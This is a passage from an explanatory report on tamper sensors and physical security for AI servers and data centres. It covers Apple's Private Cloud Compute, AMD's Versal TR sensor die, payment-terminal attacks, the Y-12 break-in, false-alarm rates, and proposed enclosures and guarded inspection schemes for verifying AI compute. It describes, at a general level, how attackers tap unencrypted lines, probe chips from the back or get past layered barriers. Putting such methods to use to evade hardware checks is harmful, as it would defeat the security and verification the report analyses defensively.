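An administrator who controls the BMC may be able to delete the entry, but undoing the nShield Connect's factory reset requires the card holders. Both products may detect opening with a simple switch under the lid, so much of the difference in their security comes from how hard it is to reverse what the switch triggers.

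### Apple's sealed AI servers

Apple has published one of the few first-hand accounts of a tamper switch in servers that run AI models. Its Private Cloud Compute service handles requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. The original version runs on servers that Apple built around its own chips.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how factory staff inventory a server's components, photograph them at high resolution, then seal the server and activate its tamper switch. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams check it again by comparing data from independent sources, while an outside observer monitors the process. Apple then issues a certificate for keys that belong to the server's Secure Enclave, the security processor inside its main chip. A user's device won't send data to a server without a valid certificate.

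The announcement doesn't specify what the switch responds to, whether it has a battery or what happens when it triggers, so it's unclear whether the switch would record an opening in transit. The order of the steps is useful whatever the switch does. Inspectors can compare the server with the photographs instead of relying on the switch alone. A false alarm on arrival also does little harm, because the server has no certificate and holds no user data yet. Apple could hold back every suspicious server at this stage without interrupting anyone's work.

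Apple assumes a sophisticated attacker might still get past these checks and alter a few servers, so it tries to stop that attacker from targeting a particular user. The user's device encrypts each request so that only a small subset of the servers can read it, and the system that selects those servers doesn't know who the user is. An outside company also relays the request, which hides the user's network address.

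A hypothetical fleet shows how this helps a weak sensor. Suppose there are 10,000 servers and each request can be decrypted by 50 of them, chosen at random. An attacker who has altered *M* servers has at least one among the 50 with a probability of about

1 − (1 − *M* ÷ 10,000)^50

With one altered server, the chance is 0.5%. To reach 50%, the attacker has to alter about 138 servers. If the switch and the inspection together have only a 5% chance of catching each altered server, independently of the others, Apple would still have a 99.9% chance of catching at least one of the 138. As before, this result depends heavily on the assumption of independence.

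Outside auditors have examined the provisioning process, but they did not try to attack the hardware. EY's *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026) concludes that Apple's controls were effective from May 2025 to April 2026. Members of three separate Apple teams must take part in issuing certificates, and each server must pass five checks. The audit did not cover physical security at the three companies that host some of the equipment. Apple reviews audit reports on those companies each year and expects them to keep camera recordings of access points for 90 days, so footage of tampering may be gone if the tampering is discovered later than that. EY also restricts who may use its report and tells other readers not to rely on it, which limits its value as public evidence.

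### What other cloud operators describe

Many cloud services protect AI workloads with a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that isolates and encrypts a customer's data so that the operator's software cannot read it. Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Proof of Cloud* that these environments are explicitly not designed to protect against attackers with physical access, so the customer has to trust the cloud company not to open the machine.

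In 2026, Apple began extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, where the servers use NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a ledger of all the Google hardware in the service. The companies can add entries, but nobody can secretly remove one. Security chips from at least two independent suppliers must attest to any part that could leak user data. The announcement doesn't mention a tamper switch. The ledger makes it hard to secretly add an unlisted server to the service, but a server stays listed even if someone opens it and attaches a probe.

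Microsoft also focuses on identity. It records each security chip's identity when the chip is made and uses these records to trace its Azure servers from the factory to the data centre, which can reveal a substituted part. AMD describes three protections for Google's TPU 8tx, an AI accelerator system: encrypted memory, a check of each accelerator's identity and settings before it gets access to protected data, and isolation while it runs. These measures help against a dishonest administrator or a counterfeit board, but they are not lid sensors, and none of these descriptions covers what would happen if a technician opened a genuine server.

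### EdgSentry: many sensors on one small module

An operator could instead add sensors to a server that came without them. CACI, an American defence contractor, sells a module about 13 mm square for this purpose. CACI's *EdgSentry* lists sensors for light, motion, pressure, temperature and humidity, along with a magnetometer, an accelerometer and a gyroscope. The module also has a microphone and a connection for a camera. A small processor analyses the readings, records the date and time of each event, and can save sound and pictures when something triggers it.

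Two of these sensors might catch attacks that the common ones miss. A magnetometer might detect the magnet an attacker holds against a magnetic lid switch, and a microphone might pick up a drill that light and pressure sensors would not detect. Fan noise could drown out the drill in an air-cooled server, so the microphone should work better in a tray without fans.

CACI puts the module's power use below 300 µW. A 220 mAh coin cell at 3 V stores about 0.66 watt-hours, enough for roughly three months at that rate. Five years would take about 13 watt-hours, close to the capacity of a phone battery. Recording sound or pictures would presumably use more. Three months is acceptable for shipping a server, but a module that guards spare hardware in storage for years would need a larger battery or regular replacements.

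CACI claims that combining the sensors helps prevent false alarms, but its product page offers no test results to support this. The sensors share a power supply, a processor and a location, so a single problem could affect all of them. One module may also be too far from parts of a compute tray to detect tampering there.

The module produces logs, alerts and signals to other devices. CACI lists USB access to all the recorded data, sound and video, but does not describe digital signatures that would let an inspector check whether someone had altered them. For an alarm to lock the server or erase its keys, an operator would have to connect the module to something that could do so.

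### Versal TR: a sensor die on the back of the chip

In November 2026, AMD announced a way to protect the silicon itself rather than the space around it, as lid switches and add-on modules do. Its Versal TR chips combine ordinary processors, AI circuits and logic that customers can reconfigure. AMD is aiming them at defence systems, financial technology, industrial infrastructure and data-centre networking equipment.

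The threat is an attack through the back of the chip. Manufacturers mount most high-performance chips face down, with the transistors towards the package and bare silicon on top. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* explains that silicon is transparent to near-infrared light. An attacker who removes the package lid and thins the silicon can watch transistors switch, or fire a laser at them to cause errors. A conventional mesh on the chip sits in the metal layers at the front, so an attack from the back doesn't disturb it.

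AMD's design adds a second die, a thin piece of silicon with its own sensors, bonded across the entire back of the main die. According to the AMD press release in TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, the design detects physical attacks and prevents the chip from starting if someone has tampered with the second die or removed it. AMD also mentions a "cryptographic binding" between the two dies but has not explained the term. TechRadar infers that the main die would reject a replacement for the second die.

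Versal TR has an additional detector for glitches, brief disturbances of the supply voltage that can make a chip skip a security check. AMD says it improves coverage, including of glitches that hit two supply lines at once. The press release does not specify what the chip does if it detects an attack while it is already running, and blocking the next start would not by itself protect keys already in use.

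TechRadar reports that CEA-Leti, a French research institute, presented a shield for the back of a chip as early as 2017. It had a winding metal track that typically triggers erasure when disturbed. Researchers at Worcester Polytechnic Institute wrote in 2024 that such defences were highly effective but expensive and highly customised. AMD would instead sell one as a standard part. Each Versal TR chip has the same footprint as an ordinary version already on sale, so customers can design with that version now and switch later.

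AMD expects to deliver the first samples in the second half of 2027, and nobody outside the company can test the sensor die before then. It expects to begin production in the first half of 2028. AMD cautions that "tamper-resistant" does not mean "tamper-proof" and that the protection covers only specified attack methods. The announcement does not change AMD's EPYC server processors, whose encrypted memory is not designed to resist physical attacks.

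The fastest of these chips, which are not meant for training large models, performs up to 369 trillion simple AI operations a second, less than a fifth of what an H100 GPU can do. Using this design on a GPU would put the sensor die between the GPU's silicon and the cold plate, so all the heat would have to pass through it. For a GPU that gives off 1,400 W over 16 square centimetres, an extra 0.1 mm of silicon would raise the temperature by only about 0.7 °C, assuming a conductivity of 130 watts per metre per degree. The wiring and bonding layers conduct heat far less well. Ten micrometres of material with a conductivity of 1.5 would add about 6 °C, and more at hot spots.

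That might be tolerable with liquid cooling, and a shield this thin would avoid many of the problems of wrapping a whole tray in mesh. But it would cover only the processor, and a model's weights are usually held in the stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor. Those stacks would need encryption or their own shield.

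## Documented failures and false alarms

AMD's sensor die would cover a processor but leave the memory beside it exposed. Researchers found a similar gap in shops' card payment terminals, where several sensors worked but protected the wrong parts.

### Payment terminals with a gap between the sensors

Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) examined two card payment terminals that were common in Britain, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, in *Thinking inside the box*. They bought the terminals online for under $20 each. A customer puts a bank card into the terminal and types a PIN, which the terminal passes to the card's chip for checking. Dishonest shop staff, customers and bogus repair engineers can all access such a terminal, so it has to resist tampering without supervision.

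The Ingenico terminal had more tamper sensors than an ordinary server. A switch detected anyone opening the case, and four contacts detected the removal of the keypad panel. One layer of the circuit board was a security mesh to detect drilling from behind, and a coarser mesh surrounded the processor. The Dione terminal had one contact to detect opening and nothing to detect drilling, but hard resin held its keypad and processor together.

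Both models protected their stored cryptographic keys fairly well, but the line between the terminal and the customer's card lay outside the strongest protection and carried the PIN and card details unencrypted. The researchers tapped this line on both models without setting off a sensor and obtained enough data to make a magnetic-stripe copy of the card and withdraw cash. They repeated the attack on a working terminal in a London shop for a BBC programme, with the consent of the shop's owner and the journalist whose card they read.

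Another sensor would probably not have solved the problem, because a good probe barely changes the signal on the line it taps and leaves the terminal almost nothing to measure. Encrypting the PIN would have made the tap much less useful, but British banks had chosen cheaper cards that could not decrypt it. Drimer and colleagues estimate that this saved the banks perhaps $1 a card on 70 million accounts. Even cards that supported encryption could be vulnerable. On 8 of the 15 cards the researchers examined, the list of supported PIN checks had no signature, so an attacker could alter it to make the terminal send the PIN unencrypted.

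An industry insider told Drimer and colleagues that each module of a closely related product met or exceeded best practice, but that nobody had told the designers how their module fitted into the whole. The payment system's core specifications ran to 726 pages, with another 2,126 pages on testing. The researchers recommend a short document that lists each secret, every boundary it crosses and what protects it at each crossing.

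Designers of an AI server could make the same list for the model's weights, the keys and the usage reports. It would include the rear connectors, drives and management network as well as the lid.

### What the approval certificates were worth

Visa had approved both terminals. The ways to qualify included showing that planting a PIN-stealing bug would cost more than $25,000 or showing that it would take more than ten hours. With some practice, the researchers could attach their tap in minutes with cheap everyday items, and they concluded that neither terminal met any of Visa's alternative requirements.

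The Ingenico terminal had also passed an evaluation under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for testing security products. The laboratory's name and report were secret. GCHQ, the British agency that oversees certification under the scheme, told the researchers that the terminal was "evaluated" but not "certified", so no certification body had supervised the work. The manufacturer usually chooses and pays the laboratory, which gives laboratories an incentive to be lenient.

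APACS, the British banks' trade association, denied that the evaluations were defective and declined to withdraw the terminals. It said that tampering was harder than the researchers described, that criminals had simpler methods, and that few terminals in Britain had been compromised. Drimer and colleagues cite two criminal cases in which prosecutors accused defendants of stealing eight-figure sums. Shell had also withdrawn chip-card terminals from its British fuel stations in 2006 after a fraud that involved tampering. APACS may have been right that criminals had simpler methods, but that doesn't explain how the terminals passed their evaluations.

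### Fifty attacks on circuit boards

The payment terminals needed encryption more than they needed another sensor. *SoK*, a review by Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, makes the same argument about circuit boards in general. They examined more than fifty real and proposed attacks and concluded that sound security architecture could have prevented most of them. In such an architecture, chips verify each other's identity, check the signatures on stored software and encrypt any data that leaves them.

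An attacker who taps an encrypted line learns nothing useful, and a message altered on the way fails its integrity check, no matter how small the attacker's implant is or where it sits on the board. The attacker has to go inside a chip instead, where the features are a hundred to a million times smaller and the tools cost far more.

In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek alleged that spies had hidden tiny chips on server boards to attack the baseboard management controller (BMC). The article gave too few technical details to analyse the alleged implant, so Harrison and colleagues discuss a reconstruction by the researcher Trammell Hudson. He showed that an implant could alter the BMC's software as it loaded, because typical BMCs did not check that the software was authentic. A signature check would defeat this attack without any sensor. Harrison and colleagues consider it a mistake that many papers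 proposing new tamper sensors cite the Bloomberg article as their motivation.

Three generations of Microsoft's Xbox games console show how security architecture can improve. The first sent secret keys across the board unencrypted, and hackers read them. The second had a much better design, but implementation mistakes let attackers in until Microsoft corrected them in the last hardware revisions. In the third, the Xbox One, the main chip treats every external signal as suspect. Harrison and colleagues knew of no successful board attack on it when they wrote. The lack of known attacks is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a test by skilled attackers would provide, and someone might have succeeded and kept it secret.

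Tamper sensors are still useful against attacks that encryption can't prevent. Simple switches, power regulators and analogue control circuits cannot run cryptographic checks. In one published experiment, researchers added a few components to a fan controller, and the fan stopped after a while. A saboteur might disable an AI server's cooling in a similar way without touching any data. Encryption also can't stop an implant that only records sound in the room, or one built to destroy the board.

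Sensors can also help protect secrets against the most skilled attackers, for example by detecting that someone has moved a chip to another board to study it. They can also serve as a backup if the architecture contains mistakes, as it did in the first two consoles. The reviewers accept that a state may be able to attack the chips themselves, in which case the chips need their own tamper detection. A state that wanted to falsify its own servers' reports would be such an attacker.

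### Electrical detection and inspection

Harrison and colleagues compare two ways to detect changes to a circuit board: measuring its electrical behavior and inspecting pictures of it.

| | Electrical detection | Inspection |
|---|---|---|
| What it uses | Impedance, signal reflections, delays, power use, electromagnetic emissions or a monitored enclosure | Images made with visible light, X-rays or other radiation |
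| When it works | Continuously if the circuit is built in, or during a check with bench instruments | Usually only during a check |
| What it suits | Probing, and changes made while the board is in an attacker's hands | Added, missing or substituted parts before installation |
| Main difficulty | Separating tampering from environmental changes and manufacturing variation | Obtaining a trusted reference and allowing for normal variation between parts |

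The choice of reference matters for both methods. A board's own earlier measurement is easy to get, but comparing against it would miss any tampering done in the factory. A known good sample avoids this problem, but even untampered boards differ slightly from one another. An AI operator could therefore inspect new trays against a known good sample and use electrical detection after installation.

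Little is known about how well either method works. Harrison and colleagues found few papers that measured how much a realistic attack disturbs a board, and no comprehensive study of how environmental and manufacturing variation affects detection. Researchers usually report which of their own test cases they caught, and different teams use different cases. Staat and colleagues came closer to what Harrison and colleagues want by reporting a detection rate for a defined disturbance, needles in a running server, but they tested only that kind of attack.

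Sensor researchers do not appear to have published a direct reply to the review. They could reasonably argue that nobody will soon redesign the unencrypted links in servers already in use, and that sensors can help protect those links in the meantime. The reviewers are not hostile to sensing, since all three helped build a collection of circuit-board images for automated inspection.

### Harmless events that lock devices or erase keys

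A sensor that misses an attack leaves no trace, but staff notice the consequences of a false alarm at once. Those consequences depend on the device. A badly seated lid on an ordinary server may only raise an alert, while overheating locks a Thales Luna card. On the nShield Solo XC, an abnormal temperature, a low battery or a failed sensor erases unprotected secrets. Entrust lists the same triggers for its nShield 5s, except the low battery.

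Shipping can combine two of these causes, because a card may get very cold in a lorry while its battery runs down. Entrust tells customers to contact support if they find signs of tampering from the journey, but does not say how many such alarms turn out to be harmless. A new card has few secrets to lose, but one moving between data centres may hold keys that its owner still needs.

Vibration seems to cause fewer problems where designers have allowed for it. A jolt that triggers no response from the nShield Connect might set off the payShield 10K's motion alarm and erase its sensitive data.

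Even a lockout that doesn't erase the keys can take time to clear. For an HSM inside one of its key-management appliances, Thales tells staff to restart the HSM before they clear the alarm and log in again. If the device that reads their physical tokens is connected, someone also has to unplug and reconnect its cable. If each recovery took half an hour, the 12 false alarms a day in the earlier fleet example would take six hours of work a day.

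### The break-in at Y-12

False alarms can do a different kind of damage when people, rather than circuits, respond to them. The Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee processes and stores uranium for the US nuclear weapons programme. It planned to spend about $150 million on security in 2012 and was known as one of the country's most secure sites. Early on 28 July 2012, three trespassers cut through three fences and defaced the building that holds its highly enriched uranium.

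The sensors worked and staff knew immediately that several alarms had gone off, but they did not promptly send an officer to look, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012). One officer silenced a local alarm without looking outside. Another checked with a movable camera but didn't notice that it showed the trespassers at the fence. A fixed camera that covered the area had been out of order for about six months. Officers who heard hammering on the outside wall took the trespassers for maintenance workers.

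A senior official told the inspectors that false alarms and the use of guards to make up for broken equipment may have made the guards complacent. The Center for Public Integrity's *Audit shows security gaps persist at nuclear weapons complex* reports that later investigations blamed persistent false alarms, many set off by wildlife, for the staff's habit of ignoring the sensors. The broken camera and poor communication also contributed, so false alarms were probably only one cause of the failure.

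The officers said that workers often turned up at night without warning. Site officials replied that such work went through an approval process, and the inspectors could not reconcile the two accounts. The guards' mistake about the hammering would be easy to repeat in an AI data centre, where repairs happen every day, so the person who receives an alarm needs to be able to see the work orders to check whether a repair explains it.

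Testing had also failed, because staff checked that security devices were sending a signal but not that every function worked. One function that would probably have revealed the trespassers as soon as they entered the security zone had been broken for an unknown time. Similarly, a server could keep sending a regular heartbeat after its light sensor has failed. Tests therefore have to trigger the sensor and confirm that the alarm reaches somebody.

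Two months before the break-in, a government assessment had found that Y-12's systems were highly likely to detect intruders. The DOE Office of Inspector General didn't dispute this, but noted that the assessment covered only the alarm system and not the site's whole security, which also depends on someone acting on the alarms.

### A better alarm system with more false alarms

At the time, Y-12 was already replacing its old alarm system with a new one, called Argus, in a project that cost more than $50 million. To save money, the site connected Argus to old sensors and wiring. Argus was more sensitive than the old system, and false alarms rose by nearly 25% when it came into use, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015).

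The site took steps to reduce false alarms after the break-in, but they still made up more than 35% of the alarms that operators handled in an average month between May 2012 and July 2014. The operators said the constant distraction made them less efficient. In a review, the site estimated that meeting all its security needs, including a full installation of Argus, would cost about $300 million, although officials later said the actual cost was unknown.

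A firmware update could cause the same problem for an AI operator. If new software samples a vibration sensor faster or filters its readings differently, harmless fan noise could trigger alarms even though the sensor hasn't changed. Operators should test the sensors and software together after each update, on a few machines first.

Staff who receive too many false alarms can ignore them, as at Y-12, raise the thresholds until the alarms stop, or turn the sensor off. A higher threshold may be justified if someone measures how much it reduces detection, but a technician who only wants fewer alarms has no reason to measure that. After a tamper alarm, an older nShield Connect offered on its screen to reset the appliance or to disable tamper detection first, according to Entrust. Disabling detection helps when a switch is faulty, but the option also lets a busy technician silence a real alarm.

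### How many false alarms guarded sites accept

When an alarm goes off without a real intrusion, the standards for guarded sites call it a "false alarm" if noise inside the equipment caused it and a "nuisance alarm" if something outside did, such as an animal or the weather. The following figures use that distinction.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (1997) sets a design goal for the boundaries of nuclear sites. *Other System Success Considerations*, part of a US military guide specification, gives alarm equipment a default limit that a buyer can change.

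| Source | Figure | Setting | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | At most one false and one nuisance alarm per zone per day | Outdoor perimeter, in zones of usually no more than 100 metres | Design goal |
| *Other System Success Considerations* | At most one false alarm per sensor zone every 30 days | US military sites | Default requirement |
| DOE Office of Inspector General | False and nuisance alarms averaging more than 35% of alarms handled each month | Y-12, over 27 months | Measurement |

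Only the Y-12 figure is a measurement, and it is a share rather than a rate. The inspectors did not publish the number of alarms or sensors, so the figure cannot be used to calculate how often one sensor triggered falsely.

The two limits would allow far too many alarms in a large AI fleet. If each of 10,000 enclosures counted as one zone, the nuclear goal would allow 20,000 alarms a day. The military limit would allow about 333 a day from equipment noise, not counting nuisance alarms.

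The commission warns that nuisance-alarm rates are extremely specific to the location and the detection method. Snow, blowing sand and animals can set off a fence sensor, while fans, changes in workload and repairs can set off a sensor in a server. The strip of ground along a fence is meant to be empty, so almost any movement there deserves attention, whereas technicians regularly have to open server trays. Engineers adjust perimeter sensors to detect a person weighing at least 35 kg, so the alarm rates of those sensors are a poor guide to how often a sensor adjusted to detect a thin probe would trigger by mistake.

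The commission advises sites to collect data for a year after installing a new system, then set rates based on their own experience. This approach would also work in a server hall. An operator of AI servers could record each alarm with its cause, the machine's workload and the response, along with the number of enclosures and the days they were monitored, which are needed to calculate an alarm rate.

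### Failures that nobody reports

Public records of tampering leave out the attacks that worked best, because victims can't report attacks that nobody noticed. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts on a company's servers, half of them clumsy and half careful, and the sensors catch 90% of the clumsy attempts and 10% of the careful ones. The company would detect 50 attempts, 45 of them clumsy. It would not know about the other 50, and it could wrongly conclude from its records that most attempts were clumsy.

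Even when people notice the damage, they may not recognise it as tampering. Drimer and colleagues describe how banks typically told customers who complained of fraud that they must be mistaken or lying. A bank that blames the customer has no reason to examine the terminal. Merchants who could have helped the researchers feared retaliation from their banks, so the researchers had to protect the merchants' identities.

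Manufacturers also publish little about tamper protection. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues explain that detailed accounts of real tamper protection are scarce, and accounts of attacks on it scarcer, because of company secrets and sensitive uses. More than 200 types of payment terminal had been on sale in Europe when Drimer and colleagues published what they called the first open evaluation. Vendors rarely publish false-alarm rates, which could put off buyers and would be hard to compare without a common test. The Y-12 figures are public because a government inspector collected them.

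The published evidence can also make sensors look worse than they are. Researchers seldom write papers about devices they failed to break, so the defeat of both terminals studied does not mean that every terminal was equally weak. The fifty attacks on circuit boards come from leaked documents, hobbyists and laboratories, and many have never been used outside a demonstration. The share of these attacks that encryption could have stopped may therefore differ from the share of real attacks it could stop.

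Drimer and colleagues propose that certification bodies pay $10,000 for each weakness that someone finds in a product evaluated at a middle level of the Common Criteria, and $100,000 at the next level up. Paying the rewards themselves would give the bodies a reason to discipline careless laboratories. A similar scheme for AI servers would also need to pay for failed attempts, since a list of successful attacks would not show how often the sensors work.

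## Sensor designs proposed for AI servers and data centres

Most of the designs for AI servers have not been built, so nobody can yet earn a reward by attacking them. One approach seals the accelerators inside an enclosure with its own sensors. Another uses guards, inspectors and cheaper sensors around ordinary machines, on the assumption that a determined state could get into any enclosure.

### An enclosure for checking how chips are used

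*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes the checking processor mentioned earlier, which sits beside the accelerator inside a sealed enclosure. A guarantee is a claim that an AI developer can prove about its accelerators, for example that a training run stayed below a set amount of computation. The guarantees are flexible because the parties to an agreement can change the rules later if enough of them sign the update.

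Petrie and Aarne think a tamper-evident enclosure is enough for claims about past use, and it probably needs no battery. Promises about future use need a tamper-responsive enclosure, because a state that has openly left a treaty doesn't care what inspectors find. This type senses tampering as it happens and erases the keys or permanently disables the accelerator, so a false alarm could leave the operator without a working device.

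In the responsive version, sensors spread around the enclosure could each trigger the response independently, so an attacker can't defeat the system by disabling one central circuit. But this is the OR rule, which produced the most false alarms in the earlier fleet example, and Petrie and Aarne also require false positives to be rare. They do not explain how to achieve both, though reserving the automatic response for a cut in the security mesh would help.

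The sensors also need a battery to keep working when someone disconnects the power. Petrie and Aarne would allow it inside or outside the enclosure. An outside battery is easy to replace, but a thief can cut its wires, so the circuit has to treat a loss of battery power as tampering. An inside battery is better protected, but staff can't replace it without breaking the seal. The rack could recharge it during normal operation, so it would only have to power the sensors during transport, storage and power cuts.

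### What a heartbeat has to contain

Petrie and Aarne do not specify the format of the heartbeat. A useful message would need to contain the device's identity, the state of each sensor and a number that changes with each message, and be signed with a key kept inside the enclosure. Without the changing number, an attacker could record messages and replay them later while working on the machine. The sensor states also have to be latched, or someone could open and close the lid undetected between two messages.

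Frequent messages leave an attacker less time, but networks lose some of them. If 10,000 enclosures each sent one message a minute and the network randomly lost one message in a thousand, about 14,400 would go missing every day. If staff responded only when three in a row were missing from the same enclosure, random losses would cause about one false alarm every ten weeks, but the response would be delayed by about three minutes.

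A broken network switch would block messages from a whole row of racks, and an attacker might break the switch on purpose. The enclosures should therefore store their messages and deliver them when the connection returns. If the stored series is complete, the fault was probably in the network. If it has a gap, the enclosure was off or damaged, and someone has to inspect it.

### A key that depends on the enclosure wall

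In Petrie and Aarne's design, the key that signs the heartbeats could come from a physically unclonable function in the enclosure wall. Noise and temperature slightly change measurements of the function, so the circuit has to repeat them and correct the remaining errors to get exactly the same key each time. This may take seconds, since measuring 500 points for five milliseconds each would alone take 2.5 seconds.

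Taking a few seconds to measure the wall does no harm at start-up. Once the machine is running, however, its working memory may hold the key, and damage to the wall doesn't remove it from there. An attacker who broke through in half a second could reach the memory before the circuit finished measuring the wall again. Active sensing is faster because it only has to detect a change in the wall, not recover a key from it. It can then erase the copy of the key in memory.

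Even with the wall, an attacker might use fine needles or a laser to probe the wires and small storage cells that the secret information passes through while the circuit reads it. Petrie and Aarne suggest placing these parts where nobody can reach them without first destroying the wall.

Losing the key stops an altered accelerator from working only if the key encrypts something the accelerator can't run without, such as its firmware (the built-in software that controls it). An attacker who obtained that firmware once could unlock every device, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a single rogue employee at the manufacturer could leak it.

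Products that protect cryptographic keys give some reason for confidence in sealed enclosures. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, IBM and Private Machines sold four devices with the highest FIPS 140 rating, and nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne expect that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but they find the cost of doing so hard to estimate. If it were $10,000 per device, a thief who needed one model could easily afford it, while a state that wanted to alter 100,000 accelerators would have to spend $1 billion.

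### Chip, tray, rack or room

The same sensors can surround one chip or a whole data centre hall. This comparison uses the fault rates from the earlier calculation based on Meta's training run and the number of accelerators in NVIDIA's GB200 rack.

| Boundary | Accelerators exposed by one breach | Cooling | Repair | Attack surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1 | All the heat has to cross a very thin wall, or the wall has to enclose the cold plate too | Staff can service the rest of the tray without breaking the seal | Small, and hard to reach without laboratory tools |
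| Tray | 4 | Needs openings for coolant and often for air | A hardware fault about every 20 months | Walls, vents, coolant joints and rear connectors |
| Rack | 72 | Needs large openings or a heat exchanger | A hardware fault about every 33 days | A large wall with doors and pipes, but the cables between trays are inside |
| Room | Hundreds or thousands | Existing cooling can stay | Staff work inside every day | Doors, floors, cables and everyone with a badge |

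One advantage of a boundary around the chip is that the manufacturer can add it early in the supply chain. To alter the chip's circuits, an attacker would probably need a focused ion beam machine, which cuts and deposits material at a microscopic scale. Petrie and Aarne would still put a larger enclosure around the sealed chip to make such tools harder to position.

Airflow is the main cooling problem for a tray. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through a metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path for a probe, with a radio sensor to detect changes in the foam's shape. For liquid cooling, they suggest keeping one loop of coolant entirely inside the enclosure and transferring its heat to a second loop at the wall. No coolant would then cross the boundary, but the heat exchanger would take up space and the inner coolant would run somewhat warmer. They report no tests of either idea.

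A rack-sized enclosure could be quicker to introduce, because it needs less adaptation to a particular accelerator and could follow standard rack dimensions. Its main weakness is frequent hardware faults. A sealed rack of 72 GPUs with one fault every 33 days would have about 11 a year, or 44 in four years. If each fault permanently disabled a GPU, the rack would need spares for more than half of its GPUs to stay sealed for four years. Many faults are less serious, so it should need fewer spares than that, but Petrie and Aarne, who would use spares to cover a "few hardware failures", may be too optimistic.

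One paper mentions a whole data centre as the extreme case of a secure enclosure. Its owner would not need new chips or sealed trays, but hundreds of people would have reasons to be inside.

### Guards around ordinary machines

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, has proposed a way for rival states to check each other's AI data centres without trusting each other's chips. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Cankaya, describes devices called network taps that would copy the traffic on the data cables and send inspectors only short digital fingerprints of it. The inspectors could later pick fingerprints at random and have the matching computations repeated in a secure room at the site.

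The scheme fails if the owner can rewire a tap or carry data around it, so it requires physical security. Cankaya calls seals, cameras and physically unclonable functions helpful, but doubts that anyone will be able to rule out tampering by a highly capable adversary soon, if ever. Cameras, sensors or vetted guards would therefore have to monitor the equipment for as long as it is in use.

The proposed sensors would continuously monitor who enters the building, which devices those people touch, the cables of the inspectors' equipment and the outer perimeter. Inspectors would check the seals and sensors only occasionally, at random. Some sensors would detect suspicious radio signals or sound from the servers and send the inspectors only alarms. This protects the owner's secrets, but inspectors couldn't distinguish a sensor that had failed from one that had detected nothing. A heartbeat, a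 regular signal that the sensor is working, would solve this problem and reveal very little.

MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) describes the barriers in more detail. A sheet-metal enclosure with maintenance doors would surround each group of eight racks. Cables, air and coolant would pass through channels with at least two right-angle bends. The design is mainly meant to block hidden radio and sound transmissions, though the bends would also stop a straight probe. It has no sensor to detect someone opening a server's lid.

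Two of the measures are cheap ways to reveal tampering. A plate of tempered glass under each rack would shatter if someone tunnelled under the building and drilled upwards. Inspectors could also set their own electronics in clear resin full of reflective particles and record where the particles lie. Anyone who cut into the resin would find it very hard to restore the pattern.

MIRI expects these layers to suffice against a covert adversary, because inspectors can keep adding layers and an attacker has to get past all of them every time. Cankaya, who also wrote the study of barriers, concedes that a state could practise in secret on a copy of the whole installation. It would still have to beat every layer at once at the real site. The argument is strong if the layers are independent, but one bribed guard might be able to defeat several of them by turning off a camera, opening a door and replacing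 a seal.

The proposals also differ on secrecy. MIRI suggests hiding how sensitive the sensors are, so that an attacker never knows what is safe to try. An owner who fears spying would probably object to a foreign device with undisclosed abilities. Cankaya wants both sides to check that these sensors behave as specified, and Petrie and Aarne prefer open designs that all parties can examine for backdoors.

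### What the cheap version would cost

MIRI estimates that parts for a group of eight racks would cost between $35,000 and $150,000. At $4 million per rack, that is about 0.1% to 0.5% of the racks' price. The estimate assumes mass production, and its upper end reflects uncertainty about the price of filters for the power cables. It excludes the cost of guards and of inspections that involve taking hardware apart.

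The inspectors' guards could cost more than the parts. At a site with 100 groups of eight racks, worth $3.2 billion in total, the parts would cost between $3.5 million and $15 million. Staffing one guard post day and night takes about five people. If each guard costs $100,000 a year, ten posts would cost $5 million a year, or $20 million over four years. Large data centres already pay for some guards, but the owner's guards can't replace the inspectors' own.

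Destructive inspections are the most expensive part. MIRI notes that taking apart ten racks could destroy tens of millions of dollars of hardware each time. If inspectors always find a device when they take apart the rack containing it, taking apart ten racks at random gives a 40% chance of catching a state that hid devices in 5% of its racks, but only about a 10% chance if it hid them in 1%. Raising that 10% to 95% would require taking apart about 300 racks. MIRI therefore suggests destroying only selected components, such as cheap ones that make good hiding places. Inspectors could also examine most of the site superficially, since that does no damage.

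With guards and one destructive inspection, the total cost for this site could exceed 2% of the price of the racks. Cankaya expects owners and governments to accept a cost below 10%, and ideally below 1%. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that 1–2% would be acceptable in ordinary circumstances, 5% if a regulation requires it, and 20% with high-level support. The guarded design could therefore be affordable even if its full cost is several times the cost of its parts.

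### When a fault looks like a violation

A missing fingerprint or a broken seal doesn't show what caused it. Cankaya points out that a mismatch might come from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. If inspectors treat every technical fault as a deliberate violation, "the agreement will quickly collapse under false positives." Cankaya compares this danger to the overconfident assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

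Ignoring faults is also dangerous, because a state that knows it can blame a malfunction has less to fear from detection. Cankaya proposes tests before deployment to learn which false positives are typical, and a procedure that both sides accept in advance. Each step of the procedure would disclose more information, until the parties could attribute the event to error or malice.

For physical sensors, an investigation might start with releasing the sensor log, then showing the camera pictures from that hour, and finally letting inspectors open the server. The number of cases matters as much as the procedure, because even one unexplained opening a week would give two hostile governments 52 incidents a year to settle. Cankaya leaves the investigation procedure open and asks what can be learned from inspections of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

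### Determined states and open seizure

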